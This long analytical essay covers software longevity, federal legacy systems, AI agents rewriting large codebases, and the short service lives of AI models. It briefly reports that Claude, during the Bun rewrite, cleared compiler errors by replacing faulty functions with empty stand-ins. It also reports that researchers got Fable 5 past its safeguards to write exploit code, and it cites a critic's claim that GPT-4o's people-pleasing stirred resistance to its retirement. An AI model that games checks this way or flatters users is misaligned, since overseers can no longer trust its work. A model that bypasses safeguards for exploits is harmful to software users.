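|---|---|
| A move, a rewrite or a deletion | 1.3 years |
| Final deletion, after following the line through any rewrites | 3.0 years |

Even the estimate of 3.0 years is probably somewhat too long. In the samples Gurov checked by hand, the software had missed about a quarter of real deletions but had almost never recorded one that hadn't happened.

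Programmers mostly delete lines of code in groups. Of 11 million line deletions, 45% came from deleting whole files, and another 19% came from removing more than 100 lines of a file at once. Within a project, Gurov's models could barely predict which lines programmers would remove in these large deletions. Given two lines, the models picked the one that would be removed sooner 54–57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better with small local edits, picking correctly 71% of the time.

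This pattern is a concern for anyone hoping to preserve a rule by writing it into software. Suppose the treaty program has a clause in its file on coastal waters that lets small boats fish in winter. If the agency drops its coastal scheme, a programmer will delete the file and the clause with it, even if the clause is clear, correct and popular with the crews. Commonwealth Bank's migration ended some rules in a similar way, when staff dropped old products.

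### Good code, or code that nobody dares to touch

A falling hazard could mean that old lines work well, because users and programmers find most of the mistakes early. It could also mean that programmers are afraid to touch old lines because they don't know what else depends on them. Spinellis and colleagues mention both possibilities and call the second "don't touch" status. A mixture of lines that differ in how likely they are to be removed could produce the same curve, even if no line became safer with age. Gurov found removal rates 12.5 times as high in fast-deleting projects as in slow-deleting ones.

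There is some evidence that old code has "don't touch" status, though it doesn't show that programmers were afraid to change it. The programmers who removed older lines tended to be more experienced and to have spent longer on the project, but long-serving programmers usually work on older projects, which have more old lines to remove. In 81 of the 89 projects, lines removed by their own author had a shorter median life than lines removed by somebody else, but authors naturally correct their own recent work.

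In the telephone study, older code had fewer faults, which gives some support to the idea that old lines are good. New faults mostly followed recent changes, so refusing to touch a working module may be sensible.

How long a line of code has lasted doesn't show whether people wanted to keep it or didn't understand the code around it well enough to change it, but a request to change it might. Suppose a treaty's limit of 100 tonnes per boat has been in the code for 30 years, and the signatories vote to lower it to 80. If the line lasted because everyone liked the limit, a programmer only has to change one number, but if it lasted because nobody understood the code around it, the change takes two years and breaks the fuel permits.

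This is why a program can change slowly while changes to it become more expensive. Suppose users ask for 100 changes each year, with values spread evenly between $0 and $100,000. The owner makes every change that is worth more than it costs.

| | Early years | After years of patching |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each change | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| Changes made per year | 80 | 20 |
| Total spent on changes | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
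| Value of the changes, minus their cost | $3.2 million | $0.2 million |

The owner now makes a quarter as many edits, but users want just as many changes as before. A new program therefore becomes more attractive every year, even though the old one would appear settled to anyone looking at its edit count and budget. The hazard of someone editing a given line can fall while the hazard of the owner replacing the whole program rises. A rule in such a program would be fairly safe from amendment until the owner replaced the program.

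The owner could also face a change that can't wait, as state unemployment offices did in 2020.

### Projects that people stop maintaining

Spinellis and colleagues studied only successful, active projects, and they warn that their results don't cover the many projects that people abandon early. Once everybody has left a project, the hazard of deletion for its lines of code falls almost to zero because nobody is there to change them. A stored copy can then survive for decades on a hosting site while the program becomes steadily less usable.

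For whole projects, researchers measure abandonment by the date of the last change. *Two Approaches to Survival Analysis of Open Source Python Projects* (Robinson, Koulecar and colleagues, 2022) followed 2,066 popular projects between 2005 and 2018. By the end of the period, the estimated chance of survival was about 60% for projects with more than 20 contributors and about 20% for the rest. A large team probably does protect a project, since the project can lose a few people and carry on. But a project that lasts ten years also has more time to attract contributors than one that is abandoned after ten months, so the effect of team size is probably smaller than this gap.

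Dependence between programs also seems to affect how long software lasts. Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2025) analysed 18,247 scientific projects in *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned Than One Might Think!* Projects that many other programs relied on tended to last longer, as did those with government contributors. Projects that relied on many other programs tended to have shorter lives.

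Both patterns make sense for an enforcing system. If banks, ports and fuel depots all built their software around the treaty program, they would have reasons to keep it maintained. If the treaty program needed 50 outside components to run, a change in any of them could create more work for its owners. A designer who wanted the system to last would therefore try to give it many dependents and few dependencies. However, Malviya Thakur and colleagues found only associations, and useful programs may attract both dependents and maintainers.

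### Federal systems since 2019

There is much less data on whole government systems. For its July 2025 review, GAO asked 24 major agencies to name the three systems they most needed to modernise, and received 69. It scored them on 16 attributes, including age, running costs, vendor support and security risks, and chose the worst 11. Five were more than 50 years old, and seven had known security weaknesses. GAO's 2019 review had already identified four of the 11 as needing modernisation.

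The US federal government spends over $100 billion a year on information technology, and agencies typically spend about 80% of that on operating and maintaining existing systems. Lehman estimated that maintenance took 70% of US software spending in 1977, according to the programming blog andygauge. The figures cover different things, and the federal one includes upkeep of fairly new systems, but they suggest that heavy spending on upkeep is normal and not a recent failure.

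The replacement rate of roughly 6% a year comes from the ten systems that GAO flagged in 2019. GAO chose these systems, which were 8 to 51 years old, from a list of 65. Together they cost about $337 million a year to operate and maintain, according to MeriTalk. Agencies finished modernising three of them, at the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Defense Department, according to FedScoop's *The GAO flagged 10 ‘critical’ legacy IT systems* (2025).

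The other seven systems were still waiting in February 2025, after about 5.67 years. If the hazard of a completed modernisation, h, was constant, then

e^(−5.67h) = 0.7

so h is about 6.3% a year. At that rate, agencies would take about 11 years to modernise half of any such group.

With only ten systems, the true rate could be very different. At 1.2% a year, a half-life of about 57 years, agencies would still have had a 2.5% chance of finishing three or more. At 19% a year, a half-life of about 4 years, they would have had a 2.5% chance of finishing three or fewer. The list is therefore consistent with nearly all such systems disappearing within a couple of decades, and also with a third of them remaining after 90 years.

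GAO's choice of systems could bias the estimate in either direction. Its publicity may have made the agencies work faster, but some of the systems were probably in bad condition because they were so hard to replace. The agencies expected to speed up, and planned to finish four of the remaining seven within a few years. If they finished all four by early 2028, the rate over those three years would be about 28% a year, more than four times the earlier rate. But GAO found gaps in most of the plans, which is a reason to doubt that the agencies will speed up that much.

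The very old systems on GAO's lists also do not prove that a system becomes less likely to be replaced as it ages. Suppose the government built 150 large systems around 1970 and replaced them at a constant 6.3% a year. About five would still be running in 2025 by chance. GAO looks for the oldest and most troublesome systems, so it would list those five and leave out the 145 that had been replaced. To test whether the yearly chance of replacement falls with age, researchers would need a list of every system that agencies were running in 1970 and the date each was switched off.

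An agency can modernise a system without retiring the old one. In GAO's podcast *Which Critical Government IT Systems Are Most In Need of Modernization?* (2025), Kevin Walsh, a GAO director, said that an agency needs a plan for shutting down the old system, or it can end up maintaining both. Only three of the 11 systems on the 2025 list had a complete modernisation plan, which would include what to do with the old system. Walsh blamed slow progress on the systems' size and importance and on shortages of money and expertise.

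A finished migration may also save less than planned. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund*, a 2026 report on a federal fund that pays for such projects, looked at six completed projects that were supposed to save money. Two had met their savings targets or were on track to, and four were not. Officials said the reasons included narrower projects than planned and higher migration costs than expected, according to Nextgov's *The Technology Modernization Fund has saved little* (2026). The head of the agency that runs the fund replied that GAO's distinction between savings and avoided costs understates the benefits. That is fair, because a new system can spare an agency future bills without reducing its current ones. But an official deciding whether to replace an old system may well look at these results and expect smaller savings and a more expensive migration than the project's supporters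 promise.

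## AI that rewrites and repairs old software

Officials expect migrations to be slow and expensive partly because people have always had to write the new code. In 2026 several companies gave that job to AI agents, AI systems that do long tasks by editing files, running commands and correcting mistakes as they go. The agents rewrote programs of half a million lines or more in days or months. If banks and governments could do the same, they would lose one of their main reasons for keeping old code.

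### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a popular tool for running programs written in JavaScript, the main language of websites. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves when a program has finished with it. Forgetting to do so, or doing it twice, caused many of Bun's leaks and crashes. The Rust language catches most of these mistakes before the program runs.

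By 2026 Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to move it to Rust, and could not have fixed bugs or added features in the meantime. He says they would never have done it. The realistic alternative was to keep the Zig code and repair it indefinitely.

In May 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, did the job in 11 days for about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner first spent three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each pattern in the Zig code into Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked through all 1,448. For each file, one copy wrote the translation and two others checked it for faults without seeing the first copy's reasoning. At its fastest, Claude produced about 1,300 lines a minute.

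None of the code worked at first. The compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, reported about 16,000 errors. Claude removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty stand-ins until Sumner changed the instructions.

The main safeguard was Bun's existing set of tests, which on Linux included over 60,000 tests and nearly 1.4 million separate checks of the program's behavior. Bun's programmers had written the tests in TypeScript, a close relative of JavaScript, so they could run on both the Zig and Rust versions. Sumner accepted the new code only after it passed every test on all six platforms, and he made sure that the machines were really running the tests.

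The new version still had 19 known faults that the old one did not. In one case, Claude had used a placeholder of 64 where the Zig code used a much larger number. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could track from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the limit. The team has fixed all 19 faults, and the Rust version also fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and sells the model that did the work, so he has an interest in making the rewrite look good. But he describes the mistakes in detail, and Anthropic has shipped the new Bun in its coding program, Claude Code, since June. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the new version in his own copy of Claude Code with a short test.

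### When the old program is the only full specification

GitHub's rewrite was larger and slower. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot coding assistant from TypeScript to more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. Toub, who led the work, writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026) that nobody could have afforded a rewrite of this size before agents. He said it took about $120,000 in AI costs and three weeks of his own time. He thinks a whole team would have needed a year or two without agents, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026).

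GitHub's team replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases in the process. A mistake in one component could reach users without the other new components failing too, whereas TSB moved all its customers to its new system on the same day. Automated tests and human reviewers checked GitHub's changes, which arrived in 128 batches averaging more than 6,000 lines each, but no human read all of the new code (Jovanović, 2026, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*). At 400 lines an hour, reading it would take one person 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. Agents can now write code much faster than people can read it, so owners have to rely on tests and on comparisons with the old program.

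The old program is a good specification because it shows exactly what the new one has to do. However, Engineer's Codex warns that agents tend to miss its hidden behaviour. Anthropic had this problem when it moved its Messages API, which customers' programs use to send requests to Claude, from Python to Rust. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week. Checking then took months, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026), and the resulting service used 70% less processor time.

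Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) explains why the checking took so much work. When a service is already in use, checking a new version can be harder than writing it, because customers come to rely on quirks that no test covers. Suppose an error message has always contained a spelling mistake, and a customer's program looks for that exact wording. A new service that corrects the spelling would pass every test but break the customer's program. Anthropic therefore checked the new service against the old one, and teams of Claude agents found and fixed the differences. The IRS had likewise compared its new Java programs with the old assembly code.

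### COBOL and the four jobs in a migration

These three programs were a few years old, and the people who understood them still worked on them, so they were not legacy systems of the kind a pension office has. COBOL programs are a harder test. In February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude could make modernising them much cheaper. IBM's share price fell, and IBM disputed the claim.

Both companies had money at stake. Anthropic sells the AI that would do the work, and IBM sells the mainframes that run many COBOL programs. Customers who leave COBOL may leave their mainframes too. The fall in IBM's shares shows that investors took the threat seriously, but they could judge no better than anyone else whether a bank could safely leave COBOL.

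A migration involves at least four jobs, and AI helps with them to very different degrees. It helps most with reading and translating the old code. An AI system that can explain an undocumented program can do some of the work that Social Security rehired retired programmers to do. At Bun's price of about 31 cents a line, translating Wisconsin's 8.6 million lines of unemployment software would cost less than $3 million. The state's modernisation contract is worth up to $16.5 million but has to cover much more than translation.

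Proving that the new code behaves like the old is harder. When an amount has too many decimal places, a COBOL program drops the extra digits unless the programmer specified rounding. A benefit of $1,234.567 becomes $1,234.56, but a careless translation might round it to $1,234.57. A tester has to notice the extra cent and find out whether the law requires the lower figure. If nobody knows, the old program may be the only remaining evidence of the rule.

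The third job is moving the data, which wasn't needed for Bun. Clerks may have typed 99/99/99 for an unknown date of birth, or used a spare field for notes, a practice no manual mentions. AI can write the conversion program and flag odd records, but if two files have different birth dates for the same person, somebody may have to contact that person.

The last job is getting approval from managers, auditors, regulators or legislators. They may be slow, but they also protect people who have no say in the timetable but would be harmed by a mistake.

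These other jobs limit how much time fast coding can save. Suppose a migration takes 24 months, with ten spent reading and writing code, eight on checking, four on data and two on approvals. If AI cuts the ten months of code work to a week, the project still takes more than 14 months. Doing the code work about 40 times as fast shortens the project by only about 40%. AI could speed up the checking too, as Anthropic's agents did, but the company still spent months on it.

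In 2025, Social Security planned to leave COBOL within months. That might be long enough to translate its code, but officials would have had to skip most of the checking that the IRS thought necessary for its new tax engine. Social Security pays about 70 million people, so if new software got one payment in 10,000 wrong, 7,000 people would receive the wrong amount. Some of the agency's work happens only once a year, such as raising benefits in January to match inflation. In a few months, testers could put data from past Januaries through the new code, but they could not run the old and new systems side by side for a full year. The IRS's engine covered only two programs, yet it went live more than a year after its own side-by-side run was due to start.

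*Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* criticises similar hopes in the software industry. It quotes a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of one engineer rewriting a million lines of code in a month. The essay calls it "dangerously naive" to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a multi-million-line system within months, and warns that board members in government and finance would love to believe it. Bun's rewrite ran at nearly 1.5 million lines a month, so the goal no longer looks naive for translation alone. The warning still applies to an organisation with few tests and decades of customers' records.

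### The replacement formula with cheap code

In the replacement formula's original example, the owner kept the old system because migrating had an expected cost of $230 million and would save only $200 million.

Suppose AI cuts the price of the migration from $150 million to $50 million. If there is still a 20% chance of losing $400 million, the expected cost is $130 million and the owner should replace the system. But cheap code may also encourage managers to hurry. If haste doubles the chance of failure to 40%, the expected cost is $210 million and the owner should keep the old system.

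| Case (in $ million) | Savings | Migration | Chance of failure | Total expected cost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write the code | 200 | 150 | 20% | 230 | Keep |
| AI writes the code | 200 | 50 | 20% | 130 | Replace |
| AI writes the code, in haste | 200 | 50 | 40% | 210 | Keep |
| AI writes the code, and the owner spends 60 more on checks | 200 | 110 | 20% | 190 | Replace |

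In the last row, the extra $60 million of checking brings the chance of failure back down to 20%. The owner is better off paying for it, since halving that chance is worth $80 million.

Cheaper code also raises the highest chance of failure at which migration makes sense, from 12.5% to 37.5%. Even free code would raise it only to 50%, because a failure would still cost $400 million.

GitHub's method instead reduces the loss from a failure. If replacing one part at a time cut the cost of a failure to $100 million, the hasty migration's expected cost would be $90 million, and it would easily pay for itself. But this works only if the owner can run old and new parts together, which TSB couldn't easily do.

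### Agents as the maintenance crew

An organisation has to keep changing its new program after the old one is replaced. Most tests of coding agents begin each task with code that human developers wrote, so they don't show what happens when an agent builds on its own earlier work. *SWE-CI* (2026) describes a test in which each change becomes the starting point for the next, so early decisions affect later ones.

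Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, measured this effect directly. They took 100 sequences of three real changes, such as bug fixes and new features, from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from the human developers' earlier work and once from their own. Hidden tests checked the results. With five agent systems and two AI models, this gave 1,996 pairs of attempts.

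Agents' task completion rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own earlier work than when they started from the developers' code. The gap grew from 4.0 points on the second change to 7.2 on the third. In one project, an agent's first change split text into lines incorrectly. The agent completed the next task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own, it reused the faulty logic and failed.

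Under a stricter measure, a change succeeds only if the new feature works and everything from the earlier changes still works. The gap on that measure was 14 points, and almost all of it came from code that was already broken.

| Condition of the agent's own code at the start | Pairs of attempts | Success from developers' code | Success from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
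| Already failed earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passed all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

When the agent's earlier code worked, it was as good a foundation as the developers' code. Pan and colleagues conclude that the debt agents leave consists mainly of broken behaviour that nobody repairs, and much less of tangled code. This is fairly encouraging for long-term maintenance by AI, because owners can test for broken behaviour. It also suggests that the rot Hanson describes need not set in quickly, though three changes are far too few to show what happens after 30 years of patches.

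*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) found that building on agents' code often adds to the maintenance burden, even over two successive changes, and predicts that this burden will compound. The study did not test whether human programmers find such code harder to work on, which would matter a great deal to an owner who later lost access to the agents.

Success rates in Pan and colleagues' study were low. The best combination of agent and model completed all three changes with everything working in 24% of sequences, equivalent to about 62% per change. An enforcing system might need 1,000 changes in a century. To have an even chance of making them all without a fault, it would need a success rate of about 99.93% per change.

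There are reasons to expect better results in practice. Stronger models than the two tested, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, were available by the time the study appeared. The agents never saw the hidden tests, so they often could not tell that they had broken something. A sensible owner would keep a test for every earlier change and make the agents run them all. But the projects were small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and a typical change affected only 17 lines, so changes to a bank's core system would often be harder.

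An owner can also have people review an AI's changes and reject the bad ones. Microsoft used an AI agent for ten months on the central code of .NET, its widely used system for building and running programs. The agent proposed 878 changes, and the project accepted 535, or 61%. Microsoft says its engineers remain fully responsible for everything they release and have not lowered their standards. This is a much better model for critical software than letting an agent work unsupervised, but it still requires engineers who can tell which changes to reject.

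### Finding flaws and fixing them

AI can also search existing software for security flaws. After accepting the Rust version of Bun, the team ran 11 rounds of review with Anthropic's AI security tool and dealt with the findings. Another program feeds test inputs around the clock to the parts of Bun that read code and data files. It passes the bugs it finds to Claude, which reproduces each one and proposes a fix for people to review. According to Sumner, the program had made 100 billion runs by July 2026, which led to about 15 proposed fixes.

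A team can easily review 15 fixes, but reviewing thousands would be much harder. Even if an AI system suggests a repair immediately, somebody has to check that the flaw is real and that the repair breaks nothing else. Every organisation that uses the software then has to install the new version.

Neglected systems are in the worst position, because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Suppose a vendor uses AI to find and fix 1,000 flaws in its current product, and 100 of them also exist in an old version it no longer supports. Those 100 flaws are now publicly known, and a pension office still using the old version has no fixes for them. Before AI, people might not have looked hard enough to find most of them. Seven of the 11 federal systems on GAO's 2025 list already had known security weaknesses.

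Most flaws never lead to an attack. But if AI doubled the number of known flaws and attackers exploited the same share, they would exploit twice as many. An old system that nobody updates therefore becomes more dangerous over time, even if its code and hardware work as well as ever.

### Accidental and deliberate entrenchment

Cheaper upkeep can cancel out the effect of cheaper rewriting, because a migration saves money by lowering running costs. If AI halves the running costs of both the old and the new system in the formula's example, the yearly saving falls from $20 million to $10 million, or $100 million over ten years. That is less than the migration's expected cost of $130 million, even after AI has cut the price of the new code by two-thirds.

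Security risks, however, favor replacement. Suppose attackers with AI have a 30% chance over the decade of breaking into the old system and causing a $400 million loss, and a new system would remove that risk. This adds $120 million to the value of replacing the old system, so the owner should migrate. But if agents repaired the old system's flaws quickly enough to reduce the chance to 5%, the added value would be only $20 million, and the owner should keep it. AI can thus prolong the life of a well-maintained old system, while giving the owner of a neglected one more reason to replace it.

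Arrangements that last only because their software is too hard to change would lose much of their protection if AI could rewrite it. If agents could have rewritten and tested the state unemployment systems within weeks in 2020, Congress would not have had to settle for a flat $600 a week. The treaty program's clause on winter fishing would also be easier to remove if an agent could trace everything that depended on it.

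The same tools would help someone who wants an arrangement to last. The treaty's managers would no longer depend on a few ageing programmers, who might retire, ask for more money or refuse to enforce a rule they thought unjust. AI agents could adapt the program to new boats and computers, and test each version against every past ruling. In 2026 a rewrite of half a million lines cost about as much as one engineer's yearly pay, although Hanson argues that preventing software rot is always expensive.

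But a rewrite can leave rot in place. Sumner wanted a faithful copy of Bun, so Claude kept the program's architecture and translated the code file by file. Claude had to untangle some circular links to divide the program into about 100 parts, but Sumner left most of the tidying until later. If each part of the treaty's program had 40 links to the others, a faithful translation would keep them. To remove them, the managers would also have to pay for a redesign, which would give agents more opportunities to change a rule by mistake.

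Opponents of the treaty could also use agents to write and test a program with different quotas, or with none, long before the old one stopped working. If both sides can get new software cheaply, the treaty's survival depends much less on the age of its code and much more on who has the authority to install a new version.

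## How long AI models and their hardware last

AI agents can maintain a treaty's software only while somebody keeps a capable model running, and developers withdraw their models quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 lasted three years and seven months, a long time for a model. An AI system enforcing a treaty would also need working chips and the continued permission of the governments with power over its operator.

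### Time in service

A model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Customers of the big developers usually don't have the weights. Their programs send requests over the internet to the developer, which runs the model. Once the developer retires the model, those requests fail. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model (*Model deprecations*). OpenAI promises at least six months for its main models, unless safety or legal problems require a faster withdrawal (*Deprecations*).

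The withdrawal dates below and Google's release dates (Google Cloud) come from the developers' own pages. The other release dates come from endoflife.date, a community-run tracker.

| Model | Developer | Released | Withdrawn | Months in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | October 2026 | 43 |
| Claude 2.0 | Anthropic | July 2023 | July 2025 | 24 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Google | February 2024 | April 2025 | 14 |
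| Claude Opus 3 | Anthropic | March 2024 | January 2026 | 22 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (first version) | Google | May 2024 | May 2025 | 12 |
| o1 | OpenAI | December 2024 | October 2026 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | April 2025 | October 2026 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | Due 11 December 2026 | 16 |
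| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 |

The median service life in the table is 16 months, the same as for the 13 versions of Claude that Anthropic has retired, counting from Claude 2.0. A list of retired models can understate service lives because it leaves out the models still in use. But Anthropic has now retired all seven models it released between October 2024 and September 2025, and they lasted 12 to 16 months. The four it released between March and June 2024 lasted 16 to 25 months.

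Models therefore go out of service much faster than old government software. At the rate estimated from GAO's 2019 list, agencies would take about 11 years to modernise half of a group of legacy systems. The median life of a line of code in a typical open-source project is 2.37 years, which is also longer than the median for these models.

Suppose the fishing treaty's managers had trained their own version of GPT-4.1 on 20 years of rulings. According to OpenAI, that version would shut down with GPT-4.1 itself on 14 January 2027. From 6 January, OpenAI will no longer let existing customers train new versions through its self-service platform. The managers would have to find another supplier or write their rulings into the instructions they send to a newer model.

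Other changes are easier to miss. Google offers names that automatically point to the latest stable version of a model, so a program that uses such a name keeps working after an update but may start giving different answers. Anthropic's newest interface no longer accepts the temperature setting, which controls how random a model's answers are. An agency that had set it to zero to make its rulings more consistent would have to find another way to keep them consistent.

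### Why developers withdraw them

Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* explains that the cost and complexity of offering models grow roughly in proportion to their number. A model on offer has to stay loaded in the memory of expensive chips even when few people use it. If one copy fills 16 chips that rent for $3 an hour each, keeping it loaded costs about $420,000 a year.

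OpenAI says it withdrew some models partly because their use was falling, and others partly to improve reliability and simplify customers' choices. Both companies describe the replacements as safer and more capable. Some withdrawn models have no listed replacement, such as OpenAI's Sora 2 video models, which it shut down in September 2026, about a year after releasing them.

These reasons apply to suppliers and would matter less to an institution that needed one particular model. A fisheries agency could afford $420,000 a year if its treaty depended on the model. OpenAI already says that some developers may be able to buy dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date.

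### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew an older model, GPT-4o, from its ChatGPT app. Some paying users objected because they wanted more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. OpenAI brought it back, then retired it from the app on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). Developers could still use some versions, the last of which will shut down in January 2027.

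The protest kept GPT-4o in the app for about six more months. OpenAI says the feedback also shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. According to VentureBeat, one critic thinks GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that it led them to resist its retirement. Old COBOL programs don't have users who defend them in this way. If the crews liked the treaty's system because it ruled leniently, they might campaign against replacing it with a stricter one. But GPT-4o's users didn't control the computers, and once most people had moved on, OpenAI could ignore the rest without losing much.

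### Weights without a service

Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Most of its retired models therefore survive as stored weights but are no longer run or offered as a service. Claude Opus 3 is an exception. Anthropic retired it in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users of its app and, on request, to developers, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

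Storage is cheap, so this promise should be easy to keep while Anthropic is in business. But to revive a model, engineers need more than its weights. They also need the program that runs them, the files that turn text into numbers and back, and chips that can run that program. If the model had separate filters or standing instructions, they need those too, or the revived model may behave differently than it did before.

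### Chips

The best-known figures on chip failures come from Meta's 2024 report on training its Llama 3 model, which recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. Faulty chips caused 148 of them, and faults in the chips' memory caused another 72. If each of those 220 faults had ruined a chip, the annual failure rate would be about 9%. The true rate of permanent failure is lower, because a restart or repair clears some faults.

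Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Story of Two GPUs*, studied two and a half years of records from a supercomputer with about 1,000 Nvidia chips. Each H100 had memory errors about three times as often as each older A100, although other critical parts of the H100 were more reliable. They estimated that a large cluster needs about 5% extra chips to cover for those that are unavailable.

Owners usually expect to replace chips before they wear out. In 2025 Meta began spreading the cost of most of its servers over five and a half years. Amazon cut the period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. These accounting periods are estimates of how long a server will be worth using. A chip can keep working for years after newer chips have made it uneconomic.

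A chip also needs power and cooling. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so Meta's cluster needed more than 11 megawatts for the chips alone, and the cooling system had to remove nearly all of that as heat. Replacement chips come from very few companies. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. A war or an embargo could interrupt the supply to every site at once, even if an institution had stored many copies of the weights.

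If new chips stopped arriving, existing models would keep running for a long time. Suppose the treaty's managers own 10,000 chips, need 16 to run their model, and lose 9% of the remaining chips every year. They could run it for nearly 70 years, or about 210 years if they lost only 3% a year. At the 9% rate, doubling the stockpile would add only seven years, because twice as many chips would also fail each year. Old chips would probably fail faster than these rates, while unused spares in dry storage would probably last longer. The managers would also need spare fans and power supplies.

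They could also use ordinary computers. Willison (2026) described running Qwen 3.8, a model with 27 billion weights, on his laptop. A much larger model can run on a desktop too, though very slowly, because the computer may have to read the weights from a disk for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. If the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and the disk reads 5 gigabytes a second, each token takes 200 seconds, and a 500-token ruling takes about 28 hours. That might be acceptable for hearing appeals, but it would be far too slow for checking every catch. A chip shortage would affect the training of new frontier models most, since training needs thousands of fast chips working together. An institution cut off from new chips might therefore keep its existing model but be unable to replace it.

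### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US government order barred foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone (Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026)). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

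The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was minor, because less capable models could find the same flaws. Anthropic had a commercial interest in saying so, but it named the models it tested, so others could check. It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to an older model. The new filter also blocks harmless requests more often than before. When Fable 5 came back, users therefore got a slightly different service under the same name.

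Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, who argues that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. For the first time, officials enforced export controls against a model already in use. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that they also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. Conner (2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare. The government has not published its framework, so outsiders don't know which models it covers.

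The two models were stopped with their weights intact and without damage to any data centre. If the fishing treaty had relied on Fable 5, one country could have suspended enforcement for all the signatories, even for reasons unrelated to fishing. The US Treasury had much less success against Tornado Cash, because no company ran it.

The signatories could protect the service from a foreign government by running a model with published weights on their own machines. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. However, running the model themselves would also let each signatory alter its own copy. A single world government would have no foreign government to fear, though factions inside it might fight over the power to shut the service off.

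### Passing a rule to the next model

For an arrangement to outlast the model that enforces it, developers have to transfer its rule to a successor. Ordinary software contains the rule as explicit steps, which programmers can translate. A model's weights don't contain explicit steps, so developers train the new model on documents and examples, then test whether it behaves as they want.

The managers could give a new model 10,000 past cases, chosen at random, and compare its rulings with the old ones. If it agreed on every case, they could be 95% confident that it would differ on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 similar cases. With a million landings a year, up to about 300 rulings a year could still differ. The test is also weak evidence of how the model would rule on cases unlike any in the past, such as the first cod raised in a tank.

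Small differences between successive models can add up. Suppose each model makes the same decision as its predecessor in 99.5% of cases, and later changes never cancel out earlier ones. After 45 replacements, which would take 60 years at the present pace, the system would decide about 20% of cases differently from the first model. Preserved weights would help, because the managers could compare each new model with the original as well as with its predecessor. But the original's training data would not cover boats or laws that appeared later, so someone would have to decide whether a disagreement was a mistake or a sensible update.

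*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) bears indirectly on this problem. It reports that training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although advising someone is quite different from facing the dilemma oneself. Training on documents about Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits.

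If this holds more widely, the treaty's managers should teach each new model the reasons for the quotas and not rely only on old rulings. However, Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

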